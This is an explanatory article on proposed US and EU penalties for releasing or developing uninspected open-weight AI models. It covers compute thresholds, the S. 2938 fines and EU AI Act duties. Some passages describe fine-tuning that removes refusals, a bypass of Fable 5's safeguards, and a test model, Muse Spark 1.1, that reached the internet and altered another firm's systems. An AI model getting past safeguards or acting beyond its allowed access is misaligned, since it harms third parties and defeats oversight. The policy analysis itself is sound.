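# Penalties for releasing or developing uninspected open-source AI models

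## What an open release is and what the law could punish

Many companies, universities and volunteer groups publish their artificial intelligence models as files that anyone may download, copy and change. Since 2025 some American lawmakers have proposed fining developers who release powerful models before a government body has tested them, and others have proposed making it a crime to build certain models. Congress had enacted neither proposal by December 2026. Both would strongly affect published models, because a developer cannot correct or withdraw a model after publishing it.

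### Weights and published files

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns the words it receives into the words it produces. A computer converts the input into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, measures how badly the model predicts real text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Anyone who has the resulting file of weights can run the model. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, speaking to TechTarget for *A legal minefield*, likened the file to "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it".

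The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and answers customers' requests from there. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" in the strict sense also requires the code, enough information about the training data to understand how the developer built the model, and a licence without restrictions on use. Few models meet that standard. According to TechTarget, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed, none of which qualified as open source. Half of the 40 counted as "open weights" and half only as "weights available", a label for models whose licences may restrict what users do. A statutory exemption for open-source models would have covered none of those 40 if read strictly, but all of them if read in the loose sense common in the press.

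Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. It needs far less computing than the original training, so a small team can adapt a large model to medical notes or to a minor language. It can also remove a model's safeguards. A model refuses to help with a weapon because its developer trained it to refuse, and that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. Further training on examples of compliance erodes it, in some cases within minutes, as MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

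Nobody can recall a published model file, because copies spread across many countries, no one keeps a list of who holds them, and each copy runs without any connection to the developer. By contrast, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was able to update the safeguards on its closed model Fable 5 for every customer at once after learning in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon had found a way round them. It trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and put it in front of the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The publisher of an open-weight model can only post a corrected version beside the old one, and anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

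### From training to use

Suppose a small non-profit rents chips, trains a model, keeps the file for a month and then uploads it to Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. A programmer abroad fine-tunes the model and publishes the changed version. A cloud company runs that version for paying customers, one of whom uses it to break into a hospital's network. A law could punish the training, possession of the file, its publication, the modification, the hosting or the break-in.

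Large-scale training is fairly easy to detect because it takes chips, electricity and money, but a penalty at this stage would apply before anyone could misuse the model. A ban on possession would reach everyone who downloaded the file, including people who never ran it. Publication is a single act with a date and usually a name attached, but it is also the act with the best claim to constitutional protection in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

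Hosts are fewer and larger than publishers. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a ban on a dangerous model could work through them because most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. An article in Lawfare describes a fight in Washington over Chinese open models that already includes liability for the companies that host them and possible Treasury sanctions.

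Modification raises the question of who authored the modified model, because the programmer abroad did not build most of it and the non-profit did not make the change. The break-in is already a crime, whatever software the intruder used.

### Penalties and fault

A civil fine is money owed to the state for breaking a rule. The regulator need not show that anyone was harmed, and a statute may set the sum per violation, per day or as a share of revenue. In a liability case, someone who was harmed, such as a hospital, sues, and a court orders whoever is responsible to pay for the damage. Prison requires a criminal prosecution, in which the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the claim need only be shown to be more likely true than not. Since only people can go to prison, prosecutors must also identify who in an organisation made the decision. Dissolution is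 a court order that ends an organisation's legal existence and winds up its affairs.

A fine set as a share of revenue might cost the non-profit little, while a fixed fine of a million dollars would probably close it. The hospital could recover only as much as the non-profit's assets and insurance would cover. Dissolving the non-profit would not stop any copy of its model from running.

How harsh a penalty is also depends on what the accuser must prove about the defendant's state of mind. Under strict liability, the accuser only has to prove the act. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, and intent means aiming at the result. Suppose the programmer's fine-tuning was meant to improve legal summaries but also removed the model's refusals, and the programmer didn't notice. Strict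 liability would punish the programmer anyway. A negligence case would depend on whether a careful person would have tested the model again and caught the change, and it could fail if standard tests tend to miss such changes. Recklessness would require proof that the programmer suspected the safeguards were gone and published anyway, and nobody could prove intent on these facts.

Drafters must also decide what a publisher has to know to be guilty. Nearly everyone who publishes a model does it on purpose, but they may not know that the model fell under the rule, that the rule required an inspection, or that the model could help an attacker. An offence of "knowingly releasing an uninspected model" might require knowledge of any of these, so a volunteer who had never heard of the law would be guilty on one reading and innocent on another.

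### What a compute threshold measures

A rule for powerful models needs a way to identify them before anyone has tested them. The usual way is a compute threshold, meaning the rule applies once training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations (additions or multiplications), often 10^26.

The number is easier to grasp when converted into chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. This figure can be checked against American export rules, which rate chips by "total processing performance", the peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that a limit of 12 million on this scale equals about 750 H100s. That is about 16,000 per chip, and dividing by 16 bits gives 1,000 trillion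 operations a second, or 10^15.

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose they achieve 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and that the run lasts 90 days, which is 2,160 hours or about 7.8 million seconds:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

32,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $2 per chip-hour ≈ $140 million

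The 40% efficiency and the price of $2 an hour are round assumptions. At 30% efficiency the run needs about 43,000 chips, and at $3 an hour the original run costs about $210 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to the cost. No plausible change to these assumptions would let a volunteer group afford the run. With 750 H100s at 40% efficiency, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

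The threshold is easy to state and to check against a computing bill, but it measures the computation used in training, which indicates danger only indirectly. Özcan and colleagues similarly treat a model's size as an imperfect but informative proxy. A programmer who fine-tunes a model above the threshold adds only a tiny fraction to the operations used to train it, so a drafter must decide whether the original count also applies to the programmer. If it does, a person with one rented machine takes on the duties of a company that spent $140 million, but if it doesn't, a model with its safeguards removed may fall outside the rule.

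### Federal law in December 2026

No federal rule in the United States requires a government test before a person publishes a model's weights. The country has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), though states including California and New York have passed their own AI laws.

The closest thing to federal inspection is a voluntary scheme under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the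 models to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". An article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such licensing without backing from a statute. The order's criminal provisions cover only the use of AI. They direct the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws, including those on computer intrusion and wire fraud, against people who use AI to break into computers.

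Officials completed the details in August but did not publish them, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still found it unclear which models the scheme covers. Outsiders know its scope only from reporting. Citing people familiar with the plan, Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the government asks for early access only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open-weight models. MacCarthy takes the exemption to include Chinese open models, but Ramkumar's headline and opening mention only those of American companies, so it remains uncertain whether Chinese models are exempt.

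Companies with closed models have reason to treat the review as not fully voluntary. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, but agreed that the state should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process. The government lifted the controls on June 30. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress article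 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases its charge partly on that limited launch. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has since said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation of these controls can mean up to 20 years in prison, but it is doubtful whether they apply to AI models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the export regulations a strained basis for the June order and noted that no export category covered model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that the Biden administration had created one in January 2025, with a broad exclusion for published weights. The Trump administration declined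 to enforce it and formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The newest federal step is voluntary too. On September 29 Trump signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI. It contains no penalties or means of enforcement (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). At a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Meta and Nvidia both release open weights, so their controls may affect some open models, but volunteer projects and Chinese laboratories have not signed the accord.

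Proposals to change this differ mainly in the act they would punish. Supporters of inspection want fines for releasing untested models, as in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill. MacCarthy would require testing for both open and closed models and ban those that fail. Backers of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw building certain models at all. Some lawmakers prefer duties that grow with the developer's size, and others would let anyone publish but make the publisher pay if harm follows. Opponents of all these proposals would allow publication and punish the people who use a model to do harm. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defends a mix of open and proprietary models, arguing that it lets defensive tools spread widely. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions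 on open models. Much of the dispute is over whether the danger arises when someone publishes a model or only when someone misuses it, and over how much penalising publishers can achieve if a developer abroad is free to publish something similar.

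## Inspection before release, enforced by fines

### The case for checking first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported a compulsory test of every sufficiently capable AI model, open or closed, before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported his statement on July 27, 2026, just after an industry letter against broad restrictions on open models. He wrote that a capable open model may be riskier than a closed one, because its developer can hardly enforce safeguards or monitor use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Testers would look for skill at cyberattacks and biological attacks, and for signs that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Amodei welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also denied some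 critics' accusation that Anthropic wanted open models banned. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and he thought a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

The letter's signatories hold that wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely and gave biology as his example. An attacker with a good enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy, while defence takes years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. He wanted tests before release, rather than either side's assumptions, to settle the question. Tests can answer only part of it, because they can measure how much a model helps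 someone make a virus, but whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on vaccine factories, hospitals and the speed of governments.

An exemption for open models would leave out the models that developers control least after release. MacCarthy illustrates this with two versions of a Meta model. During cybersecurity testing, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a mistake by the outside testing company and altered another firm's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after it had made the model available to the public. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to excuse the new version from the testing that the old one needed because Meta has decided to publish its weights. The testing company's mistake partly explains the incident, but an inspector would want to know about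 the incident before release whether or not the weights were going to be published.

Critics reply that inspecting an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch what customers do and cut them off. A better answer is that inspectors can remove the refusals themselves, as an attacker would, and judge the model by what it can then do. This does not settle how often such tests would find the danger.

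Dries Buytaert, a supporter of open weights who founded the open-source web software Drupal, concedes in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, that irreversibility is the strongest reason to restrict a release. He would still allow publication by default. He thinks a government should block a model only with clear evidence that releasing it would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, though he expected one to. His rule puts the burden of proof on the government, which can rarely meet it without a test. The rule therefore needs something like Amodei's requirement that developers test models before anyone knows whether they are dangerous, and Buytaert does accept that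 model creators should have duties to test.

### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires

The main American proposal to fine untested releases is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it on September 29, 2025. In mid-2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that day as the latest action. In September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation they had proposed.

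Section 3 applies the bill to any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or about $140 million of chip time at the prices assumed earlier. The definition has no revenue floor, no exemption for universities or non-profits, and no requirement that a system show any dangerous ability. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The threshold would therefore probably stay fixed for years while developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic anticipates this problem and suggests that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capabilities.

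A "covered" developer is a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Starting a training run also counts. The drafters did not define "substantially", which matters a great deal for open models. Removing a model's refusals takes little computation but can change what the model will do for a terrorist, so a court could find the modification trivial or substantial depending on whether it measured computation or behaviour. The original training run apparently counts toward the threshold for the modified version, since the reference to modifiers would otherwise cover almost nobody.

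The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". It does not define "open-source", but any open-weight release would count anyway because it gives others access to the system. The definition covers only actions by a covered developer. A site like Hugging Face that stores someone else's file would probably fall outside it, and so would a cloud company that runs an unmodified copy, unless a court read "owns" very broadly.

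Section 4(a) requires every covered developer to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over, on request, whatever the Secretary needs to run it. This can include the system's code, training data, weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training. A developer about to publish its weights can easily hand them over, but the training data can be harder to supply. It may be impossible for someone who fine-tunes a model by Meta or a Chinese laboratory, because they never had the original training data. The bill contains no exception for people who cannot supply what the Secretary requests.

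The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. It would run classified tests, including attacks by testers as skilled as sophisticated criminals, and give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. The tests would look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, but also significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Nobody has a standard test for whether a model will erode labour markets. The argument that an open release can't be undone is also weaker for labour-market harm, which would come slowly and from closed models as much as open ones.

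### Tested is not the same as approved

Section 4(b) of S. 2938 forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with section 4(a), which requires taking part in the department's testing and answering its requests. The bill sets no pass mark, and no clause lets the Secretary refuse a release because of test results. If the department told a developer that had complied that its model gives reliable help with a biological weapon, the developer could still publish the weights the next day without violating the bill.

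The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that works to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Its favourable analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), describes the bill's central duty as disclosure before deployment. Press coverage was less accurate. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described daily fines for tools that operate without "government clearance", and Reason (2025) reported that developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval". MIRI's author regrets that the bill requires no disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. The bill may reach a little further than that, because anyone who starts a covered training run is already a covered developer. The Secretary could therefore request materials during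 training if the department knew the run was under way.

The bill also leaves open when a developer has done enough to publish. It does not define "participate" or require the department to finish its tests before a release, so a developer who enrolled and answered every request within a few days might publish before any test had begun. A Secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep sending requests, because a developer with an unanswered request is out of compliance and may not publish. The bill sets no deadline for the government and no procedure for appeal. The Secretary thus has no formal power to refuse a release but considerable power to delay one, which would affect a volunteer project with no lawyers more than a large company.

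### What the fine would cost

Anyone who violates these duties "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation" under section 4(c), the bill's only enforcement provision. It sets no maximum and does not specify who would impose the fine or what state of mind the accuser must prove. Federal criminal statutes often use the words "shall be fined", while civil ones usually use the term "civil penalty", so it is unclear whether this fine is criminal or civil. In a criminal case, a court would probably require proof that the defendant knew the basic facts, since American courts usually presume that a crime requires a guilty mind. In a civil case, a volunteer who had never heard of the law might owe the same minimum as a company that had ignored it.

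A releaser's fine depends on how long the violation lasts. If the releaser is a non-profit that spends $20 million a year, it could hardly have paid for a $140 million training run, so it most likely fine-tuned a larger model and published the result without joining the programme. The 45 days in the table are the assumed time between the release and the non-profit's compliance.

| How a court might count the violation | Days | Minimum fine | Compared with the yearly budget |
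|---|---|---|---|
| The act of publishing only | 1 | $1 million | 5% |
| Until the non-profit joins the programme | 45 | $45 million | 2.25 times |
| As long as copies circulate, after one year | 365 | $365 million | about 18 times |

If the fine ran for as long as copies circulate, it would exceed the yearly budget on the 21st day. The programme ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it. By then, the minimum fine for a model released on the programme's opening day could reach about $2.5 billion. The non-profit could not stop the fine from growing, because it cannot delete other people's copies.

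The text gives this reading little support. The bill defines deployment as "an action taken" by a developer, which suggests that the forbidden release happens on a particular day. The duty to take part in the programme plausibly continues, so a developer would break it every day until it joined. A court that read the two provisions this way would stop counting days once the developer complied, even if copies kept circulating. Leaving the file on the non-profit's own download page might count as still giving access, but taking it down would end that part of the violation. The Eighth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids excessive fines, might also lead a court to reduce a fine many times larger than the offender's budget. Still, the non-profit would have to make these arguments in court, and the fear of losing might be enough to keep it from publishing.

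The minimum fine for one day, $1 million, is small for a large company. It is about 0.7% of the estimated cost of the chips for a training run at the threshold, and a company in a hurry might choose to pay it. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, even a full year of minimum fines would come to 3.65% of that revenue. A court could fine such a company more than the minimum, but it could not fine the non-profit less. Congress could fix most of these problems by stating that the violation ends when the developer complies and by basing the fine on the offender's means.

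### The 2024 bill and the Blackburn draft

An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, did require approval. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but a covered model also had to be accessible to users in the United States and be either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or hacking. It defined deployment to include open-source release, in almost the same words as S. 2938. It defined a developer to include anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, without the qualifier "substantially", so as written it covered the programmer who adapts one to legal summaries.

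The developer would have tested its own model with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, then submitted the results. The evaluation would have compared what people could do with and without the model, and could have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could then have opened a review, with 90 days to complete it. If it judged the safeguards insufficient, it could have forbidden deployment, but would have had to explain why. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit.

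Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model faced up to ten years in prison. Any other failure to comply, including failure to run the evaluation, was punishable by a civil fine of up to $1 million a day. Because $1 million was the maximum, the office could have fined the non-profit $5,000 for the same conduct that would cost it at least $1 million under S. 2938.

The 2024 bill required developers to notify the office before deploying a model, but no clause plainly required them to wait for its decision. A company could have notified the office, published its weights the next morning and received a prohibition three months later. A late prohibition can still work for a closed model, but it would come too late for an open model whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department had the power to set timelines by regulation and might have closed this gap that way.

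Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has included a testing programme much like that of S. 2938 in a far larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. An early summary from her office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, described compulsory participation and a ban on deployment before compliance but mentioned no fine. She released the full text as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft is nearly 300 pages long and also covers copyright, children's safety and other subjects. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) noted that Blackburn was running for governor. As of April, she had not formally introduced the bill.

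The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* quotes passages on testing that match S. 2938 almost word for word, including the ban on deployment. The magazine, which opposes the plan, gives the penalty as "up to $1,000,000 per day". If that is accurate, Blackburn's draft changed the minimum penalty in S. 2938 to a maximum, which would remove the worst of the danger for small projects.

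A wide range of groups supported the draft, many of them interested mainly in copyright or children. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network was among those who backed the testing itself, citing an urgent need to strengthen the Energy Department's ability to test the most advanced systems for strategic risks (Clarksville Online, *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, 2026).

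### Whether testing would turn into licensing

Opponents expect the difference between testing and approval to disappear once a testing office exists. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), from a blog that follows security regulation, accepts that S. 2938 gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers. But it argues that the compulsory disclosure and the fines make the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow into an active one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) makes a related objection to Blackburn's version. The think tank supports voluntary government testing, but it thinks compulsory testing reopens a settled debate over whether the United States should have an "FDA for AI models", after the agency that approves drugs. It adds that the draft gives the department no new money. S. 2938 also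 provides none, whereas the 2024 bill authorised $50 million.

The think tank also fears that hackers would steal weights from the government. It cites 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014, and a July 2025 breach at a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. Theft is a serious worry for a company whose closed model is worth billions, but it matters little for an open model, whose developer plans to publish the weights anyway. The exceptions are the weeks between the handover and the release, and any model that its developer decides not to publish because of the test results.

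The text of S. 2938 gives some support to the prediction about licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends "licensing requirements", standards and certification procedures. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Some supporters hope for the outcome that opponents fear. In its analysis, MIRI welcomes the bill as a first step and values the precedent of imposing costs on AI development.

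The sponsors reply that Congress needs the facts before it decides. Hawley said in the press release, which Capitol Releases carries, that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". Blumenthal said the companies had rushed out products that often lacked basic testing, and that a federal body should watch for threats. The bill's stated purpose is to base later regulation on empirical results, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts with rules based on marketing claims or worst-case speculation. The Secretary could only recommend licensing, which would need a new act of Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress voted to renew it.

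This answers the charge that S. 2938 is already a licensing law. It does not show that Congress would stop at testing, and the argument that release is irreversible gives Congress a reason to go further. If a model cannot be controlled after publication, a test that cannot stop publication leaves the government aware of a danger it cannot prevent. MacCarthy therefore wants to ban models that fail. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, Amodei wanted the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal, under which the evaluator could not stop a release.

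The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is meant to give the government that power without the arbitrariness that opponents of licensing fear. It covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, so the $20 million non-profit would be exempt. Fines would rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. A government agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Under one option, the agency would have to sue in court instead of issuing orders itself. But the size limits would also exempt a small group that stripped the safeguards from a covered model and published the result.

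In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were also debating whether to involve federal courts when the government wants to block a model it considers unsafe, and companies could challenge such a decision there. President Trump had said that existing powers were adequate, suggesting he would not sign a new law. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The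 Act would also base a company's audit duties on its revenue and resources.

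## Duties that grow with the developer's size

Laws in the European Union, California and New York place the heaviest safety duties on the few companies that train the most capable models, and require much less of small developers and open projects. Two bills in the House of Representatives would extend this middle position to the whole United States. S. 2938, by contrast, sets one threshold and one minimum fine for everyone.

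One argument for scaling duties with size is that a safety plan, an outside audit and a lawyer to deal with the regulator cost a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one, so equal duties weigh most on the developers with the least money. Another is that spending roughly indicates where the danger is, because few companies can pay for the largest training runs. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should concentrate on the small number of providers with the most capable models.

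Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, proposes that a developer's duties should match what it knows and controls, rather than its size. Both measures favour the volunteer, who has little money and no control over other people's copies. They give different results for a company like Meta, which is very large but has no more control over a downloaded model than the volunteer has. This difference causes problems for several of the laws and bills below.

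### The European exemption for open models

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied to developers of "general-purpose" models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computation costs about $140,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier, so a university could reach the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

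The Act puts its duties on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model and places it on the European market under its own name. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-source providers do not have to keep the documentation, inform those companies or appoint a representative. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, because the European Commission reasons that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it.

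Uploading a model to a public download site counts as placing it on the market, even if the developer lives outside the Union. The uploader, not the site, is the provider. The legal definition requires a "commercial activity", though not payment, so a volunteer could argue that the Act does not apply to a hobby project.

The exemption does not cover every model that the press calls open source. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, as does a rule that very large services need separate permission. Meta's licences for its Llama models contained such a rule for services with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer may sell optional support but may not charge for access to the model. A licence may forbid particular dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out groups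 of people. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, but need not publish the training data, so in that respect the Act requires less than the strict definition of open source.

The exemption ends when a model has what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. That much computation costs about $14 million in chip time. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duties are the same for open and closed models.

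A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk and still counts that risk when classifying the model. This rule suits open models, whose safeguards are easy to remove. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider tests its own model and does not need the Commission's approval before release.

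### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the change used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, or $47 million of chip time. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently come near it.

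If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model's training took, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model trained with 10^26 operations therefore faces a limit ten times lower if its developer kept the figure secret and they cannot estimate it.

As under S. 2938, the hard case is someone who removes a model's refusals with little compute. The European Commission's FAQ says that a modifier becomes a provider only by using more than one third of the original model's training compute. That person would fall below the threshold, although the systemic risk may have changed a great deal. The guidelines, however, call the threshold indicative and promise a case-by-case assessment. The Commission could therefore argue that a group had become a provider by publishing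 a weaponised version of a large model, but a group that had relied on the FAQ would have a good defence.

### European fines and the first months of enforcement

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. For every provider with a turnover below €500 million it is €15 million, which is most of the yearly budget of the $20 million non-profit. Small providers therefore face a higher maximum fine in proportion to their means, although the Commission may set a much smaller fine and has promised a proportionate approach.

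The power to fine began on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the date for general-purpose models, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

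On August 29 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, including how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Open-source developers must also publish that summary, so the first round of enforcement could reach them. A request is only a preliminary step, but a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical talks and to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

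Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance, but Soares reports that Meta has not. Providers who don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The 10^25 threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year.

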